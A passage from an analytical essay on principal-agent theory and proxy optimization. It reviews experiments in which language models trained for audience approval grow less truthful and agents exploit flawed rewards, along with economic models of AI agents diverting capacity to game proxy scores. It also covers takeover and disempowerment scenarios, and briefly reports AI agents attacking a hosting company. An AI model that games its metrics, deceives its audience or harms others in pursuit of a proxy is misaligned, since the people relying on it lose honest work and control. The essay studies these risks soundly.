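Ranking the parties can leave those at the bottom with nothing. Suppose a system ranks a business, which measures revenue and quality, above its users, who want diversity and well-being. If the business tells the system to maximize its measures, the final state is (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), just as if the users had no say. If it asks only for revenue and quality of at least 4 each, the system spends the remaining 68 units of budget on what the users want, and the final state is (4, 4, 5.83, 5.83), worth 19.66. A ranking therefore works well when higher-ranked parties give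 instructions that the system can satisfy, and badly when they give it something to maximize.

Legal scholars object to such rankings on grounds of loyalty, a human agent's duty to act for the principal. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) discusses a Model Spec example in which a store's assistant declines to give information about a competitor's product. Legally, such an assistant would be the store's agent, not the shopper's. *AI Agents and the Law* describes a hypothetical shopping agent with secret instructions to favor certain sellers. The user gets the item they asked for and notices no harm, but might have paid less elsewhere.

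The system must also identify its principals. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) points out that most tests of AI agents involve one user, whom the agent should help. An agent that negotiates a bill by phone, however, talks to the other side. If it tended to help whoever it was talking to, it would give weight to the other side's interests, which should have none.

When a human agent has principals with conflicting interests, one legal solution is to get every principal's consent. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes this as highly impractical, if not impossible, for a popular AI system with thousands or millions of principals.

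LaCroix treats the weights as a question of governance and offers no formula for them. On his account, a system is more or less aligned with particular principals, and it can serve one well and another badly at the same time. He separates *shareholders*, who build, deploy, use or regulate a system, from *stakeholders*, whom it affects, and expects the most serious failures where the two groups are different people. In predictive policing, for example, systems learn from arrest records, which partly reflect where the police already patrol, and the neighborhoods most affected have the least power to correct them.

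LaCroix also proposes a scaling hypothesis, that alignment gets harder as systems become more general, spread more widely and affect more kinds of people. One of his reasons is that the set of preferences everyone shares shrinks as more people join. But a system that adds up preferences doesn't need them to be shared, and in the table, having different principals was an advantage. The hypothesis is more convincing about the weights, since every new group with different wishes gives the parties more to disagree about. LaCroix presents it as a structural claim, not a theorem. The calculations here depend on every group having its own measure in the total, and a neighborhood that can't get its complaint into the system's objective has a weight of zero, however many other principals there are.

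## Experiments on what happens to unrewarded attributes

To test whether agents neglect unmeasured attributes of their work, researchers have to measure those attributes without the agents knowing. Workers who expect quality checks may maintain quality to keep their jobs, even if only quantity earns a bonus. *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) suggests that this is why earlier studies found weak or mixed effects. For example, in a well-known study of windshield installers on piece rates, workers had to redo faulty jobs at their own expense.

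### Factory workers and secret inspectors

Hong and colleagues ran an experiment with 126 workers at five factories in Fujian, China, between 2009 and 2012. The workers did simple jobs such as packing clocks or boxing alarm devices. The factories recorded how much each worker produced, but inspected at most 5% of the output and did not trace faults to individuals. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked every item and noted who had made it.

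After a baseline round, each worker did one round with a bonus and one without, in random order. The bonus paid for every unit above an hourly target, set about 24% above average output, and came to roughly 40% of base pay. In the round without a bonus, workers received only a letter encouraging them to work hard.

Output was about 16% higher with the bonus than with the letter. The defect rate, meaning the share of possible mistakes that workers actually made, was 0.9% in the baseline round, 1.2% in the letter round and 1.6% in the bonus round. By comparing each worker with their own record in other rounds, Hong and colleagues estimate that the bonus raised the defect rate by 72%. This percentage is large partly because defects were rare. Workers made none in about a quarter of their hours, so the researchers added a tiny number to every rate before taking logarithms, and they report that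 its size doesn't affect the result. Output minus defects still rose, so whether a factory would want the bonus depends on what it costs and how much harm a faulty item does.

The letter alone raised output about 9% above the baseline, and the defect rate did not change significantly once the researchers controlled for differences between workers. So the workers could speed up to some extent without making more mistakes.

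The effect also depended on how the factories normally paid their workers. Among workers on a fixed hourly wage, the bonus raised output by 29% and the defect rate by 97%. Among workers who already earned piece rates, it raised output by only 3.7%, and the change in defects was not statistically significant. Hong and colleagues kept this finding in their 2018 published version.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that quality will fall in both groups. Under some extra assumptions about the cost of effort, it predicts a smaller fall for workers on piece rates, who are already working hard on quantity. A researcher who had tried the bonus only in the piece-rate factories might have concluded that it was harmless. But the comparison between the two groups is weaker evidence than the comparison between rounds, because the researchers didn't decide which factories paid piece rates, and the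 two groups also did different tasks.

### Teachers in Kenya and India

The dispute over test-based pay that opened Holmstrom and Milgrom's paper has since led to several randomized trials. Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010), in *Teacher Incentives*, studied 100 primary schools in western Kenya. In 1998 and 1999, a Dutch charity offered teachers in 50 of the schools, chosen at random, prizes if their students did well on district exams. The prizes, such as a suit or a tea set, were worth 21% to 43% of a month's salary. To keep teachers from encouraging weak students to drop out, the formula gave a low score to any student who missed the exam.

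Scores under the formula rose by 0.13 standard deviations in the first year and 0.22 in the second. A rise of 0.1 moves a student from the 50th percentile to the 54th. About two-thirds of the second-year gain came from more enrolled students taking the exam. In most subjects, the formula gave an absent student a score of 15, while a student who guessed every answer could expect 25.

The rest of the gain came from better exam results, but these didn't carry over to a separate exam with no prizes attached, where the estimated effect in the second year was −0.02 standard deviations. Teachers were absent about a fifth of the time, as often as those in the other schools. According to their students, they set no more homework, although three-quarters of the teachers interviewed said they had set more. They held more exam preparation sessions, and students improved more on multiple-choice questions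 than on fill-in-the-blank questions.

Glewwe and colleagues found no significant decline in anything they measured, so the trial did not find the diversion of effort that critics of test-based pay expect, perhaps partly because the preparation sessions took place outside school hours and didn't take time away from lessons. The teachers seem to have done more of something that raises the measure but teaches little, which is the other kind of distortion in Baker's model. The trial could still have missed a modest loss, because the estimate for the separate exam is consistent with anything from a fall of about 0.14 standard deviations to a rise of about 0.11.

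In the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, a similar program improved work that it did not reward. *Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) reports a randomized trial in government-run rural primary schools. The trial covered 500 schools and about 55,000 students, according to a 2009 Marginal Revolution blog post also titled *Teacher Performance Pay*. Some schools had bonuses for individual teachers, some had group bonuses, and others received extra money, an extra teacher, or nothing.

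The bonuses depended on how much students' test scores improved. After two years, students in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in math and 0.17 in language. Muralidharan and Sundararaman report that these students did better on both conceptual and mechanical questions, and also in subjects that earned no bonus. A follow-up found that students who had spent five years under the individual bonus scheme were 0.52 standard deviations ahead in science and 0.30 in social studies, neither of which the scheme rewarded.

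The size of the incentive doesn't explain why the two programs turned out differently. *Teacher Incentives in Developing Countries*, an earlier version of the Indian study, puts the average bonus at 3% of annual pay. That is about 36% of a month's salary, within the range of the Kenyan prizes.

The tests are a more likely explanation. The Indian program used independently administered tests with conceptual questions, which are harder to prepare for by drilling technique. In Kenya, the government exams were almost entirely multiple-choice, and teachers could raise the average by getting more students to take them. The subjects may also have been complements, since a child who reads well can learn more science. Wang and Huang's model allows for this, since an unmeasured attribute may "free-ride" on effort put into a measured one. The Indian trial doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

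Hong and colleagues suggest that visibility matters too. A school can observe performance in other subjects, unlike the quality of a clock part. That could explain why teachers did not neglect those subjects, but not why results in them improved.

### Nursing homes that published some of their scores

A principal can create an incentive by publishing performance scores, without paying for performance. Under the Nursing Home Quality Initiative, the US government required nursing homes to publish their scores on some aspects of care. Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, finds that demand then became sensitive to the published scores. Homes improved on the aspects they had to report and got worse on the others.

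Lu finds no evidence that homes cut the resources they devoted to quality. This fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's account of an agent who shifts limited attention from one task to another, since a home that was simply saving money would probably have cut its resources too. The study examines a policy change, not a randomized trial, so other events may have affected the scores, though it is harder to think of one that would have raised the published scores while lowering the others.

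Lu's *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?* finds that nonprofit nursing homes responded as strongly as for-profit ones, improving on the aspects of care they disclosed and getting worse on those they disclosed less. Nonprofits have no owners to pay, so they might have been expected to give more weight to unreported care.

Inspections can also make quality visible, but only temporarily. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* finds that nursing homes respond strongly to a central inspection on several core aspects of care, and that nearly all of these responses drop as soon as it ends. The inspection ratings still predict which homes are better, though they are less useful for judging care on an ordinary day.

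### Language models trained to please an audience

These experiments are easier to run on an AI system than on a factory worker. Developers can measure an attribute as often as they like without changing the system's behavior, as long as they don't use the results in training and the system can't tell it is being tested.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Each model read a product description, a candidate's biography or a news article, and wrote competing versions of a message. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people with different personalities, who said which version they preferred and why. El and Zou then trained the model on the version that most of them chose. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned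 to predict the audience's reasons.

The models had instructions to stay truthful, but only the audience's approval affected their training, so truthfulness was an omitted attribute. El and Zou tested the models on 1,024 new examples per task and had GPT-4o check the messages for false claims and other harms. People then checked the accuracy of GPT-4o's judgments. The table gives the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged before and after training with text feedback.

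| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | False claims | Other harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% | Not tested |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% | Not tested |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | Populism: 26.7% → 29.9% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% | Populism: 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% | Unsafe advice: 1.6% → 1.9% |
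| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% | Unsafe advice: 1.0% → 1.4% |

Harm rose in nine of the ten comparisons. Some of the false claims were small. One trained model described a phone-style case for a sports watch as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the news article said at least 78.

The gains carried over to real people in the one case that El and Zou tested. Participants compared product descriptions from the trained and untrained versions of Llama and said which would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to its 55.9% win rate with the simulated audience. The participants did not actually buy anything.

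The experiment shows that training for approval can make a model less truthful, but not that larger gains in approval bring larger losses of truthfulness. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods, and the abstract's election figures come from different models. With the simpler method, Qwen won 50.1% of contests and its misleading sales pitches rose by 57%. Llama won 56.3% and its misleading pitches rose by 6%.

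El and Zou report a strong correlation between gains and harms in eight of ten cases, but each case has only an untrained model and two trained versions to compare. The relationship is less clear between the two trained versions. The one that won more contests was more harmful in five of the ten cases and less harmful in four, and the two tied in one.

The experiment also tests the effect of pleasing an audience more than the effect of competition between firms. Each model learned from which of its own drafts the audience chose, so a monopolist that trained a model on customer approval could get much the same result.

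### A decline or a floor?

None of these studies found an unrewarded attribute near its minimum. The Chinese workers still avoided more than 98% of the mistakes they could have made, and GPT-4o detected no false claims in over 95% of the trained Qwen model's social media posts.

These results don't contradict Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, because it describes an agent that maximizes the proxy completely and has no other goals. The factory workers got tired and may have worried about being caught. The language models presumably started with some tendency to tell the truth, and El and Zou trained them for only one pass through the data.

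The attribute models also predict a small decline under light optimization. Suppose the optimizer in the four-attribute example starts at the first-best, (5, 5, 5, 5), and raises revenue and engagement quality by 10% three times in a row, taking budget equally from the other two attributes.

| Revenue and quality | Diversity and well-being | Fall from the previous step | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
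| 5 each | 5 each | | 20 |
| 5.5 each | 4.44 each | 11% | 19.89 |
| 6.05 each | 3.66 each | 18% | 19.42 |
| 6.66 each | 2.39 each | 35% | 18.09 |

An experiment that stopped after the first step would show a modest fall in diversity and almost no loss of true utility, although the next two steps reduce true utility far more. To learn which kind of curve a real system follows, researchers would have to keep training it and measure the unrewarded attribute after each round. El and Zou's training could in principle continue this way.

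Their results on social media also fit a different outcome. The share of false posts rose for Qwen and fell for Llama, and the two finished fairly close together, at 4.8% and 5.5%. We would expect this if the audience liked a certain amount of exaggeration and no more. In that case, further training might not push truthfulness to its minimum, but two models are too few to tell.

Earlier experiments varied the strength of optimization. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt trained agents on flawed rewards in four simulated settings and made the agents more capable, for instance by giving them larger neural networks. More capable agents often scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on the true one, and sometimes the change was sudden. In one simulation, an agent controlled a car joining a highway, and its reward was the average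 speed of all the cars. Agents with small networks merged, but those with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, because one stationary car lowered the average less than merging would have by disrupting traffic. The stopped car's journey time was then as bad as it could be, which is the closest any of these experiments comes to pushing an unrewarded attribute to its worst possible value.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the whole curve for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They let one large reward model stand in for people's true preferences, trained smaller reward models on its judgments, and then optimized against the smaller ones. The true score rose at first and later fell. When they optimized by generating many answers and keeping the best, the gain in true score followed the formula

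d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the optimized model has moved from the original one, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The gain is largest at d = α/(2β) and is gone at twice that distance. The surplus from a distorted performance measure follows a curve of the same shape as the pay rate rises.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger reward models allowed more optimization before the true score fell. The true score is a single number, so their curves don't show which attributes declined. The true score rose and then fell in only a minority of the worlds that Karwowski and colleagues simulated.

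### Testing the effect of more tools

Wang and Huang do not test whether more tools lead to more neglect of unevaluated work, but they propose future experiments that vary the number of tools, the number of attributes that the evaluation covers, the agent's budget and the reward weights.

A good test of Wang and Huang's prediction would compare four groups of models, with few or many tools and with or without training against the evaluation. Their account would gain support if that training harmed unevaluated work more in models with many tools than in models with few. Giving a model more tools and finding that its unevaluated work got worse would not be enough, because the job may be harder with fifty tools than with five, and a model with no evaluation might also do worse.

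The experimenters would also have to decide how strongly to reward the measured attributes, because the model's prediction depends on that. They would need a measure of the unevaluated work that is never used to train the agent. In Fujian, the secret inspectors provided this measure.

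## What the models predict for an economy run by AI optimizers

In the factory and language-model experiments, one party chose the reward. But if thousands of firms in an economy use AI systems to maximize profit or engagement, each firm sets its own objective, and its results depend on prices, wages and what its rivals' systems do.

### AI agents that divert part of their capacity

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models an economy of many small, identical firms. Each firm has AI capacity A and hands it to an AI agent. The agent spends a units on useful work and diverts the other b units to raising a proxy score, for example by getting software to pass a test without making it work. The owner knows the agent's objective but can't control how it uses the capacity. The owner then hires L workers, and output is

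y = z L^ℓ a^γ

where z is productivity and the exponents ℓ and γ add up to less than one. The agent maximizes

m × profit + ψ ln(1 + b/b₀)

The weight ψ measures how much the agent values the score, and b₀ determines how quickly further diversion stops adding to the score. A firm expects to keep a fraction m of its profit. This fraction can be below one because one firm's agents can harm other firms, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If agents across the economy divert X units in total, the chance of a disaster that hits everyone is q = 1 − e^(−ξX). After a disaster, people keep only a fraction ρ of their income, so m = 1 − q + ρq.

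An agent that diverts anything does so until

mγY/a = ψ/(b₀ + b)

where Y is total output. The left side is the expected profit from one more unit of useful work, and the right side is what that unit would add to the proxy score.

Prices restrain diversion because each remaining unit of useful work earns more when agents do less of it. Firms also want fewer workers, so wages fall and the profit from each unit rises further. In Pinter's main example, where ℓ = 0.4 and γ = 0.2, if every agent halved its useful work, the profit from one more unit would rise by 59% at unchanged wages and by 74% once wages fell. Most of the restraint therefore comes from diminishing returns rather than falling wages.

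The risk of disaster works in the opposite direction. A disaster destroys profit but leaves the agent's score untouched, so an agent that expects one has less to lose by diverting. This effect would vanish if a disaster cut the score in the same proportion as profit. When it is present, expectations can be self-fulfilling. In the example, output would be 1 with no diversion, a disaster destroys 99% of output, and three levels of diversion are consistent with agents' expectations.

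| Diverted capacity | Chance of disaster | Expected output after losses |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 0.86 |
| 35% | 83% | 0.16 |
| 87% | 99% | 0.015 |

The middle row is unstable, because a small error in what agents expect leads to a larger error in what they do. Pinter measures this response with a feedback coefficient, Γ. If agents expect one more unit of diversion, they divert Γ more units themselves. Expectations settle down when Γ is below one and run away when it is above one. A single equilibrium is guaranteed if

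ξ(1 − ρ)(A + b₀) / 4(1 − γ) < 1

and in the example this expression is 1.7.

A small change in the agents' objective can therefore have a large effect. With ψ at 0.020 or less, an economy without diversion is an equilibrium, so agents can have a flawed objective and never act on it. As ψ rises from 0.020 to 0.0272, diversion in that equilibrium grows to about 15%. Above 0.0272 the equilibrium disappears, and in the only one left, agents divert about 90%. If agents expect the level of diversion they last saw, ψ would then have to fall below about 0.0167 to bring diversion down again.

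In Pinter's model, useful work never falls to zero, whereas the omitted attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem fall to their minimum. This result depends on the assumptions that the agent gives profit full weight and that firms can produce nothing without useful AI work. The first assumption matters more here because profit in the model accurately measures useful output, so prices push agents back toward what customers pay for. Prices would not protect clean air or a community's well-being if no customer paid for them.

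Pinter has no data on how much capacity real agents divert, so he asked each of four language models three times for plausible numbers. Their central estimates imply a single equilibrium, with diversion of 1% to 6.6% and a chance of disaster between 0.1% and 1.3%. These results rest on language models' guesses about AI agents, and the low diversion comes mostly from the guesses themselves. Of 36 further scenarios that the language models supplied, two implied a chance of disaster of about 68% and 83%.

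### Too much capacity, or capacity in the wrong place

Owners in Pinter's model anticipate that their own agent will divert part of any new capacity, but they ignore how their purchase affects everyone else. When all firms expand, they bid up wages, which makes useful work less profitable and leads every agent to divert more. The extra diversion makes a disaster more likely, which hurts people directly and encourages still more diversion. As long as agents divert something and Γ is below one, a small coordinated cut in capacity makes people better off. In one example, society gives up 0.200 in utility for the last unit of capacity and gets back 0.141, and welfare is highest when firms install 14% less capacity than they would without coordination.

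With two industries, the conclusion can reverse. If people want software and devices together, then when device makers install more AI, software becomes relatively scarce, its price rises, and software agents have more reason to do useful work. Pinter constructs a case in which agents divert 61% of capacity in one industry and 0.25% in the other. Expanding the second industry slightly reduces total diversion and raises welfare, so a small tax on AI capacity helps in the first industry but does harm in the second. Across 27 variations of the agents' reward weights, a small expansion of the second industry raised welfare in 25 but reduced total diversion in only 14. Total diversion falls only if the two goods are hard to substitute for each other. With ℓ at 0.4, it can't fall once their elasticity of substitution reaches 3.5.

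Owners can also pay to verify the agents' work, which lowers ψ. If every firm verifies more, useful output and wages rise, and useful work becomes less profitable again. More verification alone therefore does not always help, but moving a little spending from capacity to verification does.

The theorem about omitted attributes assumes one optimizer. Pinter's model allows a comparison between one and many because it lets a common controller direct the agents of several firms. Solving his equations with the numbers from the main example shows that one optimizer isn't always more dangerous than many. Without any chance of disaster, separate agents divert 1.4% of capacity, while a single controller with the same objective diverts 8% because it takes into account that diversion lowers its firms' wage bill. With the chance of disaster included, separate agents divert at least 3%, and the single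 controller diverts nothing because all the losses it would cause fall on firms it runs.

### Competition that makes incentives too strong

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer can protect unmeasured work by offering a weaker bonus. A firm that has to compete for staff may be unable to do this. Sandy Weill, a former head of Citigroup, told the US inquiry into the financial crisis that a bank that didn't match its rivals' practices would lose its people. *Bonus Culture* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016) shows how competition for staff can prevent firms from weakening bonuses even when every firm understands the damage.

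Workers in their model do a measured task and an unmeasured one, such as avoiding excessive risks. They do the unmeasured task only because they care about it. Some workers are more talented at the measured task, and employers can't tell which ones. Suppose a unit of effort on the measured task is worth 10 to the firm, a unit on the unmeasured task is worth 12, and each extra unit of measured effort displaces half a unit of unmeasured effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula then gives a best bonus rate of 10 − (0.5 × 12) = 4. If employers could see talent, they would pay everyone that rate and compete for workers through salaries.

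Because firms can't tell who is talented, one that offers talented people a high salary also attracts applicants who only claim to be talented. A high bonus rate discourages these applicants because they would earn less from it. Suppose talented workers produce 2 more units of measured output for the same effort. Firms must then raise the talented workers' bonus rate to 7, where others no longer gain by imitating them. If workers value each unit of the unmeasured work at 5, the talented workers' effort on the measured task rises from 2 to 6 and their effort on the unmeasured task falls from 4 to 2. The joint surplus, which includes the worker's satisfaction and fatigue, drops from 74 to 68.

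No firm gains by going back to a rate of 4, because less talented workers would apply. Each firm also ignores the pressure that its bonuses put on rivals. A single employer instead sets the bonus rate of less talented workers too low, at about 3.6, so that it can pay talented ones less. If a fifth of workers are talented, the average loss of surplus per worker is 0.075 with one employer and 1.2 with perfect competition. Workers do better under competition, but total welfare is highest at an intermediate level of competition. If the two tasks are complements, competition is always more efficient.

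Bénabou and Tirole cite evidence for this account's claims about pay. For instance, variable pay rose and fixed pay fell after two episodes of deregulation in US banking. The evidence about neglected work is more circumstantial. Science also became more competitive, and retractions of articles increased tenfold between 1977 and 2010 while publications grew by 44%, but other changes could explain the rise in retractions.

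*Incentives in Markets, Firms and Governments* (Acemoglu, Kremer and Mian, 2004 draft of an article published in 2008) reaches a similar conclusion in a model without bonuses. Parents hire teachers each year and pay them according to the ability they infer from past test scores. A teacher can raise scores by teaching well or by drilling for the test, which teaches nothing. Parents know how much drilling to expect and discount the scores accordingly. But a teacher who stopped drilling would look less able than the others, so they all continue.

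Suppose that x units of effort on either teaching or drilling raise the score by 2√x, and that an extra point today adds 0.90 to later wages. Teachers then put 0.81 units of effort into each activity. Students learn 1.80 and total effort is 1.62, so the net value, learning minus effort, is 0.18. If a point added 0.50 to later wages, the net value would be 0.50, the most that any reward for scores could achieve. The market is still the best arrangement when drilling raises scores much less than teaching does.

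Firms can weaken teachers' incentive to drill students by putting teachers into teams and publishing only the average score. But an owner who can see each teacher's results has a reason to privately reward drilling. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that governments can sometimes commit to weak incentives when firms can't, which may help explain why governments run schools.

These mechanisms only partly apply to AI. An AI system doesn't pretend to be talented to get a job, so Bénabou and Tirole's argument applies to the people who build and manage AI systems. Acemoglu and colleagues' argument applies more directly to firms that sell AI services. A developer whose customers judge it by benchmark scores faces the same problem as the teacher, even if the customers know that every developer trains for the benchmark. Hiding results within a team is also unlikely to help, since the operator of an AI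 system can record everything it does.

### Does agency theory support a slow catastrophe?

In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described how an economy of optimizers might go wrong. He expected machine learning to improve people's ability to achieve what they can measure much more than their ability to achieve what they can't. Police forces would reduce reported crime without preventing crime. Companies would increasingly raise profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and investors would grow rich on paper while losing real control over resources. He called this a slow-rolling catastrophe, since no single step would look like a disaster. In the second part of the scenario, some AI systems seek influence for its own sake, and many of them fail together in a crisis.

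The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*. He had earlier disputed Eliezer Yudkowsky's fear that a small, obscure AI might suddenly improve itself and take over the world, arguing that most innovation has been incremental and spread across many industries. Christiano's scenario requires no such leap, but Hanson argued that it doesn't fit the large literature on agency failures. He gave the example of a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs agents to manage a kingdom. He wrote that it is far from obvious that the child does worse on average with smarter agents, and he suspected the opposite.

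One response, *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, noted that economic models rarely include one kind of failure, advisers deposing a child ruler. A comment in the same discussion suggested comparing how often advisers deposed child rulers and adult rulers, to see whether the gap in ability between principal and agent matters. Historians could in principle make this comparison.

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson then reviewed the principal-agent literature and concluded that its findings don't transfer easily to AI. Economists usually measure an agency problem by the agent's rent, the extra amount the agent earns because the principal can't observe everything, but this covers only part of what could go wrong with AI. Few models have agents who are more intelligent than their principals, and small changes in a model's assumptions can change its results. Hanson has pointed out that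 some models pair a principal of limited rationality with a fully rational agent, without producing huge rents. Carlier and Davidson still think agency models are useful, because AI agents could use rents to build up wealth and influence.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's own model supports Hanson, because its principal can always drop a bad measure, whereas the designers in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's basic model cannot change the proxy they chose. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether principals can keep adjusting the objective. *Bonus Culture* complicates this, because its employers are free to lower bonuses but competition for workers keeps them from doing so.

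The losses in these market models are limited. In the example above, competition destroys about 8% of the surplus from a talented worker. Only Pinter's model produces anything like a catastrophe, because it assumes that diversion can cause one. Agency theory explains why an economy might neglect what nobody measures, but it is much less useful for predicting how bad the neglect would get.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they depended on people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI systems replace that contribution, governments and companies have less reason to care what people want, even if no agent cheats its principal and nobody builds a system with hostile goals. The argument is verbal, not mathematical, and it assumes that votes and property rights would not be enough to protect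 people's interests without the leverage that work provides.

An exercise in Pinter's paper illustrates the difference between the two concerns. He lowers the share of tasks that need human labor from 65% to 55% and keeps AI capacity fixed. Agents then divert 6.6% of capacity instead of 11.4%, and output rises by about 5%, but wages fall by 11%. The agents follow their owners' interests more closely while people who live on their wages become poorer. In the model, the same households own the firms, so they get the money back as profit, but many of them would not if ownership were concentrated.

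Pinter also assumes that agents' objectives never change. He contrasts this with Ely and Szentes (2025), who treat AI as self-propagating software under natural selection, and Chassang (2026), who asks whether alignment with human welfare survives in populations of interacting agents. If selection acts on objectives, a carefully chosen objective might not last, because the systems that spread would be the ones whose objectives help them spread.

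### From one optimizer to an economy

The optimizer in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has power over every attribute and faces no opponent. An economy contains rivals, customers, courts and voters, and each can protect some omitted attributes.

Competitors protect an attribute when they can earn something by doing so. A newspaper that sells trustworthy reporting, for example, may restore some of the trust that a recommender has eroded. But competitors that sell the same thing tend to remove any existing protection. Suppose two platforms each have the budget of 100 from the four-attribute example, need revenue of 2 to survive, and compete for users who notice only quality and diversity. The winning platform spends nothing on community well-being, which leaves quality and diversity at 6.93 each and true utility at 15.86. A platform that kept well-being at 5 would have a true utility of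 18.92, but users would leave because they would see only 11.92 of it, compared with 13.86 on the other platform. A residual weight on well-being might protect it in a monopoly, but here it puts a platform at a disadvantage.

**Customers.** In that example, competition rescues diversity because users notice it. A monopolist that optimized revenue and quality would have cut diversity to zero and ended at a true utility of 14.14. Customers who can leave protect what they can see and what affects them personally. A firm can weaken this protection by changing what customers see. El and Zou's models won more sales contests partly as their messages became less accurate. A firm can also make leaving harder, which is easy on a social platform where a user's friends would have to leave too.

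A legal minimum raises the floor of an attribute, and an optimizer that respects the law will push the attribute down to that floor and no further. The law must define the attribute well enough for someone to enforce it. The theorem assumes floors are fixed, but firms can lobby to lower them, so a sufficiently capable optimizer of profit would treat the legal floor as another thing it can change.

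Liability can protect attributes that nobody thought to put in an objective, because courts can award damages for harm that no law listed in advance. It works only if victims can trace the harm to a firm that is able to pay. Neither condition holds in Pinter's disaster, which results from the combined diversion of firms that are each too small to affect the risk noticeably, and which leaves nobody with the money to pay. An optimizer could also reduce its owner's liability without reducing the harm, by making the cause harder to trace or by moving risky work into a company with few assets.

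**Voters** can change the rules for every firm at once, which solves the problem of the platform that lost its users by behaving well. Regulation reduced pollution from American factories in roughly this way. Voting may be the strongest protection on this list, but voters too must notice what they are losing, and AI systems increasingly write and select the information they see.

For these reasons, the theorem's conclusion is too strong for an economy as a whole. It applies best to attributes that few people notice and whose loss causes no traceable harm, especially if they decline slowly. For those attributes, many optimizers may be no better than one, because the optimizers all omit them and competition eliminates any restraint.

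### What we should expect to see

These models make different predictions, and researchers could check most of them with measures that firms neither control nor train on.

| Model | What we would see if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell | An unmeasured attribute keeps falling as optimization increases | It settles well above its floor while the measure still rises |
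| Pinter | Agents divert less when useful output becomes scarce and expensive | Diversion does not respond to prices |
| Bénabou and Tirole | New competition for talent brings larger bonuses and less unmeasured work | Unmeasured work improves as bonuses grow |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | Sellers put more effort into visible tests than buyers want, even when buyers discount the results | Sellers cut back once buyers stop trusting the tests |
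| Christiano | Official figures improve while independent checks do not | Both improve together |

Bénabou and Tirole offer a test that needs only pay data, not a measure of the neglected work. If the share of earnings inequality that comes from performance pay rises as competition increases, competition has become harmful. If the share falls, competition is still helping. The test relies on their simple model with two kinds of worker.

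Pinter's jump between equilibria would be harder to anticipate. Just before the low equilibrium disappears in his example, agents divert about 15% of capacity. An observer who had seen diversion rise gradually from zero would have little reason to expect it to jump to 90%. One warning sign would be that each small increase in the agents' weight on their score raised diversion by more than the last.

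Christiano's prediction is the hardest to test, because in his scenario the optimizers eventually influence the independent checks as well. The best time to set up those checks is therefore before the optimizers can influence them. Hanson's view can be partly tested, because if smarter agents serve their principals better, owners who delegate more to AI should do better on measures their agents can't influence, such as whether an outside inspector finds that a house they paid for is sound.
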